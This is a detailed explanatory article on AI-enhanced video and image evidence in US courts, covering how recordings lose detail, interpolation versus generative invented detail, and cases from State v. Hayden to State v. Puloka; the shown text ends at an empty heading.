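# AI-Enhanced Evidence in Court and the Problem of Invented Detail

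## How recordings lose detail and what courts ask of an enhanced copy

AI-enhanced evidence is a photograph, video or sound recording that someone has made clearer with machine-learning software before a lawyer shows it in court. The source material is usually poor, such as footage from a shop camera mounted too high or a phone held by someone running. Examiners have brightened, sharpened and enlarged recordings like these for decades. All of that counts as enhancement, which means any deliberate processing meant to make a recording, or a feature in it, easier to see or hear. Generative models are newer, and they fill in detail according to patterns learned from other images. Their output can include realistic content that the recording does not support. Researchers call such content hallucination, and a plainer name is "invented detail". Whether a court can rely on an enhanced image depends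 largely on where its detail came from.

### What the camera keeps

A digital camera focuses light onto a sensor, a grid of tiny light-sensitive cells. Each cell adds up the light that reaches it during the exposure, and the camera converts the total into a number. That number and its place in the grid make up a pixel. In an 8-bit grey image, the number runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, while a colour image has three such numbers per pixel. Detail smaller than the patch of scene that one cell covers is lost in the total. If a whole face spans 12 pixels, a scar and the skin around it probably share the same number, and no playback setting will separate them.

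Movement also blurs detail. A car travelling at 15 metres a second moves half a metre during an exposure of one thirtieth of a second, so each character on its number plate smears over its neighbours. Low light adds noise, which is random variation in the pixel values. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so a sensor cell that collects 100 on average will typically be off by about 10, or 10 per cent. In daylight the same cell might collect 10,000 and be off by only 1 per cent.

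Then the device compresses the file to save space. JPEG, the common photo format, cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mix of patterns, from a flat tone up to fine stripes and checks. It rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns. If the step is 40, every strength between −20 and 20 becomes 0, and the block loses that pattern. Video formats do something similar, and they also store many frames only as blocks copied from other frames and shifted, plus small corrections. A hard square edge in a surveillance still may therefore come from the compression rather than the scene.

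### One grey pixel, eleven million originals

Restoration means trying to work backwards from the degraded recording to the scene. But the steps above are many-to-one, so different scenes can produce the same recording. For example, a low-resolution camera might average a 2×2 block of grey pixels into a single pixel with the value 128. Many sets of four values have that average, so the single pixel isn't enough to recover the originals.

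They must add up to 4 × 128 = 512. There are 22,632,705 ways to write 512 as an ordered sum of four whole numbers from 0 upwards. Some of these use a number above 255, which an 8-bit pixel cannot hold. Subtracting 2,862,209 such cases for each of the four positions removes 11,448,836, but that subtracts six arrangements twice (the ones with two 256s and two 0s), so they go back in:

22,632,705 − 11,448,836 + 6 = 11,183,875

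When each two-by-two block of 8-bit greyscale pixels is averaged into a single pixel, 11,183,875 different blocks produce a value of exactly 128. One is flat grey, another is dark on the left and bright on the right, a third is the mirror image of that, and most are speckle. Two neighbouring pixels of 128 could have come from about 125 trillion combinations of blocks.

Most of the possible original blocks look like nothing in the real world, and an honest restorer can use that fact to narrow the possibilities. Further recordings help more. If the camera shifted slightly between video frames, each frame holds different sums over the same scene, and together they rule out many candidates. Averaging 16 frames of a motionless scene cuts random noise to a quarter of its original level. These methods use additional measurements of the event itself. A single bad frame doesn't contain enough information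 to determine which possible original was the real one.

### Three kinds of processing

The mildest kind of enhancement adjusts recorded values. Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a dark doorway have values of 30, 34 and 38, which a viewer sees as uniform black. Subtracting 30 from each and multiplying the results by 20 gives 0, 80 and 160, which a viewer can tell apart. The differences were already in the file. The adjustment also multiplies the noise by 20 and sets every pixel above 42 to the maximum of 255, which erases any differences among those pixels. But anyone with the original file and the two numbers can repeat it.

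Interpolation enlarges an image by computing new pixels from neighbouring recorded ones with a fixed formula. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body that publishes guidance for forensic examiners, describes the usual formulas in SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings*. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies the closest recorded value. Bilinear enlargement takes a weighted average of the four closest, with more weight on the nearer ones, and bicubic does the same with sixteen. Here is a block with 40 and 200 in its top row and 80 and 160 in its bottom row, doubled in each direction:

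| Row of the enlarged block | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 40, 200, 200 | 40, 80, 160, 200 |
| 2 | 40, 40, 200, 200 | 50, 85, 155, 190 |
| 3 | 80, 80, 160, 160 | 70, 95, 145, 170 |
| 4 | 80, 80, 160, 160 | 80, 100, 140, 160 |

The 85 in the second row, for example, is nine sixteenths of 40, three sixteenths each of 200 and 80, and one sixteenth of 160. The bilinear block looks smoother, and it contains values the camera never recorded, but all of them are calculated from the four it did record. SWGDE calls it a common misconception that enlargement increases detail. Enlargement may make existing detail easier to see, but it may also mislead in small ways. Nearest-neighbour copying can make a round tyre look jagged, and bilinear averaging can blur hard edges. For measurements, SWGDE generally prefers nearest neighbour because the edges stay where they were. Screens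 and video players also interpolate without notice, so a jury may be looking at interpolated pixels even when nobody has enhanced the recording.

Unlike methods that apply a fixed formula to the recorded pixels alone, generative enhancement also relies on what a model has learned from other images. Developers degrade copies of a large collection of sharp images, then adjust the model's internal numbers until it turns those copies into something close to the originals, or at least something that looks like a real photograph. The choice between those two targets matters a great deal. Suppose that in the training images, blocks with surroundings like those of the earlier grey pixel of 128 were always vertical edges, half of them with 28 on the left and 228 on the right and half the other way round.

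A model trained to keep its average squared error low will output 128 in all four places. This looks blurred and is wrong by 100 at every pixel, for a squared error of 10,000. A model trained for realism will output one of the two edges, because real photographs in this example never show the blur. The edge looks crisp, but half the time it is the wrong one and is off by 200 at every pixel. Its average squared error is therefore 20,000, twice that of the blur. Researchers have proved a general version of this trade-off. Checking the result against the recording doesn't help, because both edges average to 128.

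The model's choice is arguably a well-informed guess, but the information comes from other photographs. If nine in ten training blocks had the dark side on the left, then a dark left side is the better guess, and it might help an investigator looking for leads. The guess adds no measurement from the night in question to the 128 that everybody already had, yet the finished picture shows it as sharply as the parts the camera captured. SWGDE warned examiners in 2022 that with machine-learning methods it can be hard to identify what processing took place and to repeat it accurately.

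### Relevance, authentication and the deepfake

US federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, and many states have close equivalents. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) gives the text as of December 2024. In Colorado Lawyer's *Substantive, Demonstrative, or Illustrative?* (2026), a judicial officer gives the usual order of analysis as relevance, authentication, the weighing of probative value against prejudice, and then hearsay and other objections. No rule requires this order. When a technical process produces an exhibit, the judge must also consider whether the method is reliable, which fits most naturally before weighing probative value against prejudice.

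Rule 401 sets a low bar for relevance. An item is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. A clearer view of who drew a gun easily meets this standard, provided the added clarity is real. The Colorado Lawyer article links relevance to accuracy in re-creations, using the example of an expert who re-enacts a fall from a balcony with a mannequin. If the victim was 5 feet 1 inch tall and the mannequin is 7 feet, the test may be irrelevant to the actual fall, and the court may need expert evidence to decide whether it is.

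To authenticate an item under Rule 901, its proponent must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the proponent claims it is. The judge need not be convinced, as long as a reasonable juror could be. One accepted way to authenticate the output of a process is to describe the process and show that it produces an accurate result. The wording of the proponent's claim therefore matters a great deal. "This is the file that the software produced from the phone video" is easy to support, but "This is what the phone recorded, only sharper" is a much larger claim. A party who wants to prove the content of a photograph also generally needs the original or a duplicate, which Rule 1001 defines as a counterpart that accurately reproduces the original. A proponent could fairly argue that a brightened copy meets that definition, but it would be hard to argue the same for a copy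 with content drawn from other people's photographs.

Public worry about AI in court has centred on deepfakes, synthetic images or recordings that pass for genuine ones. Feigenson and Carney (2025), in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence*, point out that knowingly introducing one would almost always require perjury by the authenticating witness, fraud on the court by the lawyer, or both. They expect professional sanctions and ordinary ethics to keep most lawyers from trying it, and they think generative tools will mostly enter court through people who want to present the facts more clearly. An enhanced copy made for that purpose starts from a genuine recording, and usually nobody hides the processing. But the threat of a perjury charge, which helps deter deepfakes, does not deter a witness who sincerely believes that the software recovered a face.

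### Reliability and Rule 403

Two older decisions still shape how American judges test a technical method. In one, *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court held that a scientific method must have gained general acceptance in the relevant scientific community. Most states have since abandoned this test, but Washington still uses it, and Mullen (2026) argues in *Frye Is So Last Century* that it should stop. According to ALFA International's *Daubert Standard*, Washington courts ask whether the scientific community accepts the underlying theory and whether techniques exist that use the theory and can produce reliable results. In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington judge applied this test and excluded an AI-enhanced video.

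The US Supreme Court took a different approach in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (November 2025) summarises for image examiners. The judge may consider whether anyone has tested the method or could test it, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has passed peer review, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. These are guidelines, and a method need not satisfy all five. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the approach from scientists to technical experts, such as the tyre-failure analyst in that case. SWGDE tells examiners to expect a direct question about error rates, which is very easy to answer for a contrast adjustment. To answer it for a generative model, someone would have to compare the model's outputs with undegraded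 originals, using recordings like the one in dispute, and examiners seldom have such originals in casework.

In federal court, Rule 702 now requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. The "more likely than not" wording dates from December 2023. Some lower courts had been treating flaws in a method as a matter for jurors to weigh, and *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the drafting committee's reporter, explains that the amendment rejects that practice. The change matters especially for enhanced images because a juror who has seen a sharp face will find it hard to discount it later.

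Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion of the issues or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. The word "substantially" makes admission more likely. However, invented detail adds nothing to the recording's probative value, and it makes the picture more persuasive, which can increase the danger of misleading the jury.

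### Proof or illustration

How strictly these requirements apply depends on the exhibit's purpose. A substantive exhibit is proof of what happened. Jurors may conclude from an admitted photograph of a room that a table stood by the window, even if no witness mentioned it. A demonstrative exhibit, in common usage, only illustrates testimony, as a timeline or a sketch of a basement does. The Colorado Lawyer article criticizes the inconsistent use of the term. It reserves "demonstrative" for things such as a glove of the same make and size as the killer's, which jurors may examine and rely on, and calls exhibits with no probative value of their own "illustrative aids."

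An enhanced still can be offered as proof or used to illustrate testimony. A prosecutor might offer it to prove that the object in a man's hand was a pistol. A bystander might use it to point out where people stood, while the jury also sees the original footage. For the second use, the witness has to confirm that the picture fairly represents the testimony, and small inaccuracies may not matter. But if a generative model added the pistol, jurors can see it in both cases, whatever the lawyer calls the exhibit.

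Under Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, an illustrative aid is not evidence. The judge may refuse to allow one on grounds much like those in Rule 403. The aid also stays out of the jury room during deliberations unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause.

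## Enhanced images that courts admitted before generative tools

American courts had very little law on computer-enhanced images in the 1990s. In *State v. Hayden*, Judge Kennedy (1998) found only one published case that mentioned enhancing fingerprints, a 1990 Texas appeal in which nobody had objected to the process. Over the following decades, defendants in Washington, Connecticut, California and Wisconsin objected to enhanced images. None of the disputed exhibits came from a generative model, but every dispute involved the concern that a computer had added something to the picture.

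### Prints on a bed sheet

In May 1995 police found Dawn Fehring dead in her apartment in Kirkland, Washington, with bloody handprints on the fitted sheet of her bed. A fingerprint examiner cut out the five areas with the most blood and prints. He treated them with a dye that turns the protein in blood navy blue, then rinsed them to lighten the background. The contrast was still too low to find the eight matching points he needed for an identification. He took the pieces to Erik Berg, an imaging specialist at the Tacoma police, who photographed them digitally and used software to filter out the colours and patterns of the fabric. In Berg's images the examiner found 12 points of comparison on one fingerprint and more than 40 on a palm print. He concluded that both prints belonged to Eric Hayden, who lived in the same building.

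Hayden argued that the method failed the Frye test because its forensic use was recent and the software had not been designed for forensic work. He called no expert and offered no literature, while the prosecution had two experts and five journal articles. The Washington Court of Appeals doubted that the process was novel, but applied Frye because no appellate court had yet ruled on the question. It found no significant dispute among qualified experts and upheld Hayden's murder conviction.

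The court also distinguished removing interference from adding content. It called Berg's work "a subtractive process in which elements are removed or reduced; nothing is added," and contrasted it with "image restoration", which it took to mean adding things that are not there, based on preconceived ideas of how the result should look. Examiners now use "restoration" more broadly, for instance for reversing a known blur, and the court's definition fits generative enhancement much better than it fits this broader use. A paper at a 1987 FBI symposium had already reported that fingerprint examiners often disapproved of enhancement at first because they thought it added nonexistent detail.

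Subtracting a fabric's weave from a fingerprint image can still distort the print. Because the weave repeats at regular intervals, software can represent the image as a sum of waves, weaken the few strong waves that carry the weave, and recombine them all. An article that the court cited covers this technique. But fingerprint ridges also repeat, roughly every half millimetre. If the threads have a similar spacing and direction, the filter weakens the ridges too. It can also leave faint stripes near sharp edges.

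The judges' best answer to this was to compare the fabric with the enhanced photographs themselves, and they saw nothing in the photographs that was missing from the fabric. Their comparison carries more weight than the trial court's finding of "a zero percent margin of error", which Hayden had not challenged. The opinion describes no test of the method on prints from known people, and Berg admitted that he had never before taken a print off fabric.

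Berg later developed a print-enhancement program called More Hits. According to American City and County's *Digitized Prints Can Point Finger At Innocent*, he urged defence lawyers to ask whether an image had been enhanced, and to make the examiner show what he did and explain his training. In a Florida murder case, the defence attacked a More Hits print as "junk science" and called an art professor who compared the process to making trick photographs. The jury acquitted, but CRN's *Digital Photos Pose Issues In Court* reports that the jurors had no major objection to the software and mainly thought the print didn't prove the defendant was the killer.

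### Bite marks in Connecticut

In *State v. Swinton* (2004), the Connecticut Supreme Court asked whether the witness presenting a computer-made exhibit knew enough about the process for the defence to cross-examine him. The full opinion, available on FindLaw as *State of Connecticut v. Alfred Swinton*, is unusually detailed on what each witness knew.

Carla Terry died in Hartford in January 1991, and the medical examiner photographed crescent-shaped bruises on her breasts that looked like bite marks. The prosecution offered two sets of computer images to link the marks to Alfred Swinton. One set was autopsy photographs enhanced with a program called Lucis. Timothy Palmbach, who oversaw the state's forensic science division, explained that a photograph has around 255 levels of contrast and the eye can distinguish at most 32. Lucis lets the user select a narrow range of those levels and makes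 the small differences within it easier to see. Palmbach repeated the process on a laptop in front of the jury and compared the enhanced pictures with the unenhanced ones.

The other set of images showed Swinton's teeth over the bruise. Constantine Karazulas, a forensic dentist, supplied tracings and plaster models of the teeth. Gary Weddle, a chemistry professor, scanned them and combined them with the photographs in Adobe Photoshop while Karazulas sat beside him for seven or eight hours. Weddle made the teeth translucent in some overlays. Karazulas recalled that they spent two or three hours adjusting the transparency until they had what they thought were the biting edges and could move them to the marks.

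Swinton objected that neither witness could explain the software properly. The court upheld the admission of the Lucis photographs but ruled that the trial judge should have excluded the overlays. Palmbach did not know the algorithm and had seen no published error rate, but he had run the program himself and could describe each step. Karazulas could not say how the teeth became translucent or whether the program had bent the image to allow for the curve of the breast, and at one point he told the trial court, "Judge, you got me." Weddle, who might have been able to answer these questions, did not testify.

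For future cases the court adopted six considerations:

- The equipment is standard in the field and in working order.
- A qualified person operated it.
- That person followed proper procedures for input and output.
- The software is reliable.
- The operator programmed and ran the equipment correctly.
- A witness can identify the exhibit as the output in question.

A judge may weigh these guideposts differently from case to case. The evidence that Lucis was reliable was rather thin. Palmbach relied partly on the manufacturer's marketing papers, and he tested the program himself by enhancing a photograph of a bite that Karazulas had made on his own arm. Palmbach insisted that the program added nothing, but the judges thought it was "creating" part of the image to the extent that it revealed what nobody could see before. They also said that a glance at the two versions could not settle the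 matter, because matching teeth depends on millimetres.

The court found the overlays inadmissible but decided that they had made no difference to the verdict. Karazulas had already identified Swinton as the biter in 1998, without either program, and claimed to have been just as certain then. Several witnesses also testified that Swinton had made incriminating statements. His conviction and 60-year sentence stood.

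DNA testing later excluded Swinton as the source of saliva from the bite mark, and Karazulas withdrew his identification. A judge set aside the conviction in 2017, and prosecutors dropped the charge in 2018. The error was inferring from the bruise that one man's teeth had made it, and a sharper picture of the bruise could only make that inference more persuasive. The exoneration did not depend on any fault in the Lucis photographs, which may well have shown the bruise accurately.

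The court examined the software much more closely than the bite-mark analysis. Swinton's lawyers had filed two motions challenging the bite-mark testimony, then withdrawn them for "legal and strategic reasons". When Swinton argued on appeal that bite-mark evidence was unreliable in general, the court disagreed in a footnote and cited other courts that had allowed it. Joette Katz, the justice who wrote the opinion, later recounted the arguments over Lucis and Photoshop in her article *Junk Science and the Evolution of Criminal Convictions*.

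### A street fight followed across several cameras

Photoshop caused fewer problems in a California case sixteen years later, when the person who had used it testified. In August 2016 a man known in court papers as M.C. tried to calm a fight outside a San Diego café, and someone slammed him headfirst onto the road. He remains paralysed from the shoulders down. Cameras at nearby businesses and a bystander's phone recorded the brawl, but none of the footage showed who threw him.

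The prosecution's analyst, Grant Fredericks, synchronized the recordings by matching small movements, such as a step seen from two sides. He then placed a coloured arrow over each person he could follow from camera to camera. One recording had the wrong aspect ratio, which made people look too wide or too narrow, and he corrected it with cubic interpolation. He testified that every pixel in the other recordings kept its recorded value.

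Hung Tran, whom the jury convicted of assault and mayhem, called the video "doctored" and argued that Fredericks had taken over the jury's job. In *People v. Tran* (2020), the California Court of Appeal found no evidence of falsification and rejected both complaints. Fredericks had left people unmarked whenever he could not be certain who they were, so no arrow identifies Tran at the moment M.C. hit the ground. The synchronized videos established that the phone footage, which shows Tran punching M.C., began 2.7 seconds after the fall. Nobody else approached or left in between. An eyewitness had testified that the man who threw M.C. was the man who then punched him.

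California law divides computer exhibits into animations, which illustrate testimony, and simulations, which calculate a conclusion. An animation need only be fair and accurate, while a simulation must pass the state's version of Frye. The Connecticut court had declined to use these categories and preferred one fairly strict standard for everything. The California judges classified Fredericks's work as an animation and compared his arrows to a witness marking an X on a map. Jurors also had the raw footage and could ignore any arrow they disagreed with. Advocate Magazine's *Video-tracking evidence is admissible in California* calls the case the first authority in the state to admit such evidence.

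Jurors could ignore the arrows, but that option was less useful than it sounds. The trial judge had found that following these people without Fredericks would be "impossible", so a juror who doubted an arrow had little else to rely on. Another analyst with similar training could have checked Fredericks's work and disputed it, because his Photoshop files recorded where he had placed everything in every image. Tran's lawyer called no expert to do so.

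### Pinch-to-zoom in the Rittenhouse trial

Kyle Rittenhouse shot three men, killing two, during protests in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in August 2020, and claimed self-defence. Prosecutors believed that drone footage showed him pointing his rifle at protesters just before Joseph Rosenbaum, one of the men he killed, chased him. Rittenhouse was tiny in the frame, so on 10 November 2021 a prosecutor wanted to enlarge the image using pinch-to-zoom on an iPad.

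At the Rittenhouse trial, defence lawyer Mark Richards objected that iPads contain "artificial intelligence" that lets people view things "through three dimensions and logarithms", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Judge Says No Pinch-to-Zoom of Images Without Expert Testimony* (2021). He argued that the software was "creating what it thinks is there, not what necessarily is there." The Independent noted that Richards also said he knew nothing about the technology. According to Bauer (2021), in *Blow-up at Rittenhouse trial over enlarging photos and video*, Judge Bruce Schroeder told the prosecution to bring an expert who could show that zooming did not distort the images. The prosecutors played the footage without zoom instead. When they asked Rittenhouse to confirm that his gun was raised, he said he couldn't see it.

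The next day the prosecutors offered stills that James Armstrong of the state crime lab had enlarged with forensic software. Armstrong agreed that the program added pixels and that he could not say for certain what colour they were. The defence called this distortion. Schroeder examined the stills with a magnifying glass, admitted he found the technology difficult, and let the jury decide how much weight to give the images. According to NBC Chicago's *Rittenhouse Trial Judge Allows Jury to Weigh “Pinch-to-Zoom” Enlarged Image Evidence*, he warned the prosecutors that a conviction would "fall like a house of cards" if the method turned out to be unreliable.

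Richards had described a generative model, but ordinary zooming only interpolates, using a formula that contains no information about what rifles look like. Jerian makes this point about bicubic interpolation, the method in dispute, in *Image Enhancement Is an Essential Part of Forensic Video Analysis*. He is right about this, although he has an interest in the answer because he runs a company that sells enhancement software to police forces.

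The defence was correct that enlargement adds pixels. Branca's *Rittenhouse Trial Day 8*, which openly favours the defence, gives the example of a patch of 192 by 108 pixels enlarged to 1,920 by 1,080. Branca says the patch has a tenth as many pixels as the final image, but it has a hundredth. The software would therefore have to calculate about 99 of every 100 pixels on the screen, and those pixels would add no information about the scene.

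Interpolation can still mislead a viewer a little. In a row of pixels with the values 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200, one common bicubic formula, placing new pixels halfway between the old ones, puts a 30 just before the edge and a 210 just after it. This creates a thin dark rim and a thin bright one that the camera never recorded. Smoothing can also join a few coarse blocks into a bar, which a juror who has heard about a rifle may take for a barrel. But a formula like this cannot create a rifle where the recording has only pavement. David Forsyth, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told the Associated Press that there was "no way" any means of enlarging a photograph would create objects or handguns. That is true of the methods in dispute at the trial, but generative enlargement can create such objects.

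Armstrong's testimony supported a better objection. He could not explain how his program chose the new colours, though Palmbach had been equally vague about the Lucis algorithm and the Connecticut court had accepted him. More seriously, by Branca's account, Armstrong told the jury that he had not compared the enlargement with the original, although another analyst had reviewed his work. Fredericks, the analyst from the San Diego case, thought the defence was right to challenge both methods. In FOX6 News' *Kyle Rittenhouse trial*, he pointed out that nobody can exactly repeat a pinch-to-zoom gesture, which is a problem if an appeal court later needs to know what the jury saw.

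The original drone video became an issue again during deliberations, when the defence asked for a mistrial, complaining that prosecutors had given it a lower-quality copy than their own. *Rittenhouse jury resumes deliberating after 2nd mistrial bid* (Tarm, Bauer and Forliti, 2021) reported the request as the jury entered its third day. The jury then acquitted Rittenhouse on every count, so no appeal court reviewed the enlargements, and Schroeder's rulings set no binding precedent.

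### What the other side could check

Of these courts, only Connecticut's wrote a new standard for enhanced photographs and other computer-made exhibits. Taken together, though, the rulings favour a witness who can explain the processing, an original to compare with the result, and steps that another examiner can repeat, all of which give the opposing party something to check.

The witness does not need to have written the software. The Connecticut court reviewed three earlier decisions on enhanced video, from Arkansas, Georgia and Florida, and found that in each one the person who enhanced the video testified in detail about how it was done. Unprocessed footage requires much less testimony. eDiscovery Law's *State v. Melendez* (2009) summarizes a later Connecticut ruling that distinguishes technology that merely presents evidence from technology that creates it. In that case, a camera operator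 could authenticate unmodified surveillance video by confirming that it matched what he had seen at the time.

An original image helps only a party with the time and means to use it. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Jackson* (2026), an unpublished decision, prosecutors magnified two surveillance videos of a drive-by shooting mid-trial. A detective who had seen only a silhouette in the back seat then described a heavyset man with a dark complexion, a fedora-style hat and a rifle. The court upheld the convictions, reasoning that the defence had held the original videos since before trial and could have magnified them itself. California judges were similarly lenient in a 2011 case in which the prosecution failed to disclose that it had enhanced its photographs. eDiscovery Law's *People v. Saibu* (2011) reports that the trial court offered the defendant a chance to find an opposing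 expert, and the appeal court thought that was enough.

Repeating an examiner's steps shows that the examiner reported them honestly and can expose a mistake, but the more basic limit of this check is that everyone who follows a faulty method will get the same faulty result. A generative model run twice with the same settings and the same random numbers can return the same invented face both times. Comparison with the original is a stronger check, and it worked in *Hayden* because the judges could see the handprint on the sheet. If the original shows a face as a dozen grey pixels, judges have nothing to compare the new eyes and mouth with.

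## State v. Puloka: the AI-enhanced video that was excluded

On 26 September 2021 a fight broke out in the parking lot of La Familia, a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington. Joshua Puloka opened fire, killing three people and wounding two more. A bystander recorded about ten seconds of the violence on an iPhone. Puloka's lawyers hired a videographer, who sharpened the clip with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program trained on other footage. On 29 March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough of King County Superior Court refused to let the jury see the sharpened version. Jonathan Hak, a Canadian lawyer who specializes in image evidence, knew of no earlier ruling by a criminal court on whether to admit AI-enhanced video, according to NBC News' *Washington state judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video as evidence*.

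### Two accounts of a shooting

Puloka did not deny firing. His lawyers said he had been trying to calm things down when someone assaulted him and gunfire broke out, and that he fired back in self-defence and hit bystanders by accident. KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported a harsher version from court documents, in which one of the victims swung at Puloka, and Puloka started shooting as he fell and hit the man twice in the back as the man ran away. Four bystanders were also hit, and two of them died.

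A jury's choice between these accounts could depend heavily on small details, such as which way a man was facing or whether he was holding anything. A shaky phone clip records such details badly. In a small, blurred figure, a hand holding a gun and an empty hand may differ by only a few dark pixels, and a generative model has to produce a detailed image from those pixels.

### A film-maker and a forensic analyst

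The defence expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had worked with video since 1993 and called himself a videographer and film-maker. He acknowledged having no forensic training and had never handled a criminal case. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that he enhanced seven videos, and that the defence planned to use at least the iPhone clip, which the witness had first shared on Snapchat. Racherbaeumer ran it through Topaz and then through Adobe Premiere Pro, a standard editing program. Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka* reports that he could not tell the judge which videos Topaz's models were trained on, whether they used generative AI, or whether forensic analysts used Topaz. He agreed that the algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

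The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, the analyst who had placed the coloured arrows in the San Diego street-fight case. He had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. He told the judge that Topaz had added about sixteen times as many pixels as the original frames contained, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed. The program had changed the shape and colour of objects and removed artefacts, the visual flaws that compression leaves in a recording.

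Analysts use the flaws that enhancement removes. Compressed video stores some frames whole, which Fredericks called reference frames. A predictive frame reuses data from earlier frames, and a bidirectional frame can also use data from later ones. If a dark shape appears beside a man's hand in a predictive frame, an analyst wants to know whether the phone recorded something new there or carried over a block from a moment before. Fredericks said that nobody could tell from the Topaz version. But the bystander's file still existed, and he could analyze that instead. His objection is a good reason to keep the original in evidence, but a weaker one for excluding an enhanced version shown with it.

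In a written declaration, Fredericks added that every pixel was new and that the result had only "the illusion of clarity". Puloka's lawyers called such criticism "exaggerated and overblown". They argued that anyone who compared the two videos could see that the enhanced one was a "faithful depiction of the original". Comparing them can reveal a jacket that changed colour or a hand that disappeared, but it can't confirm detail too small for the phone to record.

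### Whose acceptance counts

Washington uses the Frye test, which the fingerprint images in *Hayden* had passed in 1998. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the technique was novel, so Puloka had to show that the relevant community accepted it. Much then depended on which community the judge chose. Film-makers often use Topaz. Cizek's *Detail Versus Fidelity* mentions a documentary director who used it to enlarge 25 hours of footage from 320 by 240 pixels to 4K. If the relevant community had been people who produce video, the defence would have had a respectable argument.

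McCullough chose forensic video analysts and found that they had not peer-reviewed Topaz, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. Others shared Fredericks's view. George Reis, a forensic video analyst and former crime scene investigator, told NBC News that using AI to clarify images in casework was premature and needed research first. Amped, which makes software for forensic examiners, had said in February 2024 that AI was not reliable enough to enhance images for legal use.

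The choice makes sense, because film editors work to please an audience, and a tool's popularity among them is no evidence that a sharpened hand is holding the right object. But acceptance by a forensic profession doesn't prove accuracy either. Forensic dentists defended bite-mark comparison for years, and it helped send Alfred Swinton to prison. Computer scientists who study image restoration might have been a better community than film editors or forensic video analysts, since they routinely test models against undegraded originals. They have also published a good deal on invented detail, so Puloka's video would probably have been excluded under their standards too.

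*When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's column for defence lawyers, sets out the order's three other grounds. Washington's Rule 702 requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful, and the defence had offered no validation testing. This was the biggest weakness in its case, and a modest experiment could have begun to address it. The defence could have filmed actors in a parking lot at night, some holding guns and others holding phones. It could then have degraded the footage to match the bystander's clip, run it through Topaz with the same settings, and counted how often an object came out wrong.

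McCullough's ruling on relevance is harder to defend. He held that the enhanced clip failed Rule 401 because it "does not show with integrity what actually happened". But relevance is a low standard, and the clip presumably still showed roughly where people stood and when they moved, as recorded by the phone.

Rule 403 was a better reason to exclude the enhanced video. The original was available, so the enhanced copy could add only clarity, and nobody had shown that the clarity was real. The judge weighed this small benefit against confusion of the issues, "a muddling of eyewitness testimony" and a long side-trial about the software.

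Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 that courts should treat AI video as a visual aid, like reconstructions of how an accident might have happened. The comparison is imperfect because jurors can usually recognize a reconstruction, but an enhanced clip looks like better footage of the event.

A second defence expert, Matt Nodel, could still base his testimony on the original video, which both sides used at trial. On 2 May 2024 the jury found Puloka guilty on all eight charges. FOX 13 Seattle's *Joshua 'Everybodytalksabout' Puloka sentenced to life in prison* lists them: one count of first-degree murder, two of second-degree murder, three of manslaughter and two of assault. Kent Reporter's *SeaTac man sentenced to life in 2021 Des Moines triple murder* gives only five counts at sentencing on 21 June, three of second-degree murder and two of assault. The six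 homicide verdicts covered three deaths, which may explain part of the difference. McCullough sentenced Puloka to life without parole. As of December 2025, according to Resch, no appeal court had reversed the ruling excluding the enhanced video.

### Sixteen times the pixels

Fredericks's figure of sixteen times as many pixels, which most accounts of the case repeat, proves very little, because ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, as it did to the Rittenhouse stills. When an image is enlarged four times in each direction, 15 of every 16 pixels are extra, whether the analyst uses Topaz or the bicubic method that forensic analysts have used for decades.

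The complaint that every pixel was new has the same weakness, because brightening a photograph also changes nearly every pixel value. Fredericks himself had used cubic interpolation in San Diego to correct a recording's proportions, and the court admitted the result.

The important difference is the source of the new pixel values. Bicubic enlargement computes them from the recording using a fixed, public set of weights that is the same for every picture. A learned model computes them from the recording and from parameters that its developers adjusted during training. If they had trained it on different footage, those parameters would be different, and the same ten seconds of phone video of the same shooting would come out looking different.

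Eric Yang, the chief executive of Topaz Labs, similarly told Cizek that software can't go back and fill in what was really there, "So you're always generating pixels." He would not describe the company's training images and videos, which he said contained some of the "secret sauce". The more conservative models use only nearby texture, while the most creative ones also use what the picture seems to show, such as a man's face. He said that more detail generally means less fidelity. Video AI has more than 30 models, so an examiner who tells a court only that he used Topaz has left out the important fact of which model he used.

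In *Using Topaz AI for Legal Video Work*, a thread on the company's forum, some customers also describe invented detail, including unwanted faces in hair, grass and gravel. The software gave one user's refrigerator the texture of skin, apparently because the model misclassified small printing on it as a tattoo. It also turned the sponsor's name on a distant racing car into something like a bar code. Another user warned that changing the detail settings can produce a very different face.

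A company that makes videos for law firms started the thread by asking whether Topaz changed a recording or merely enhanced it. The company had already used the program on several surveillance recordings, including one of a person tripping over something. Topaz Labs replied that it "strongly" recommended against using Video AI for any forensic or legal application. In *Digital Parallel Construction*, Resch dates the statement to March 2024, the month of McCullough's ruling.

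This advice supports the ruling only up to a point. A software company has reason to disclaim courtroom use even for a fairly accurate product, because it doesn't want its engineers called as witnesses. Yang's memory of the case is also unreliable. He told Cizek that the defence had wanted to prove "it wasn't the person", that Topaz had objected, and that "eventually they didn't" use the video. In fact, Puloka claimed self-defence, and the judge excluded the video.

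### Repeating a mistake exactly

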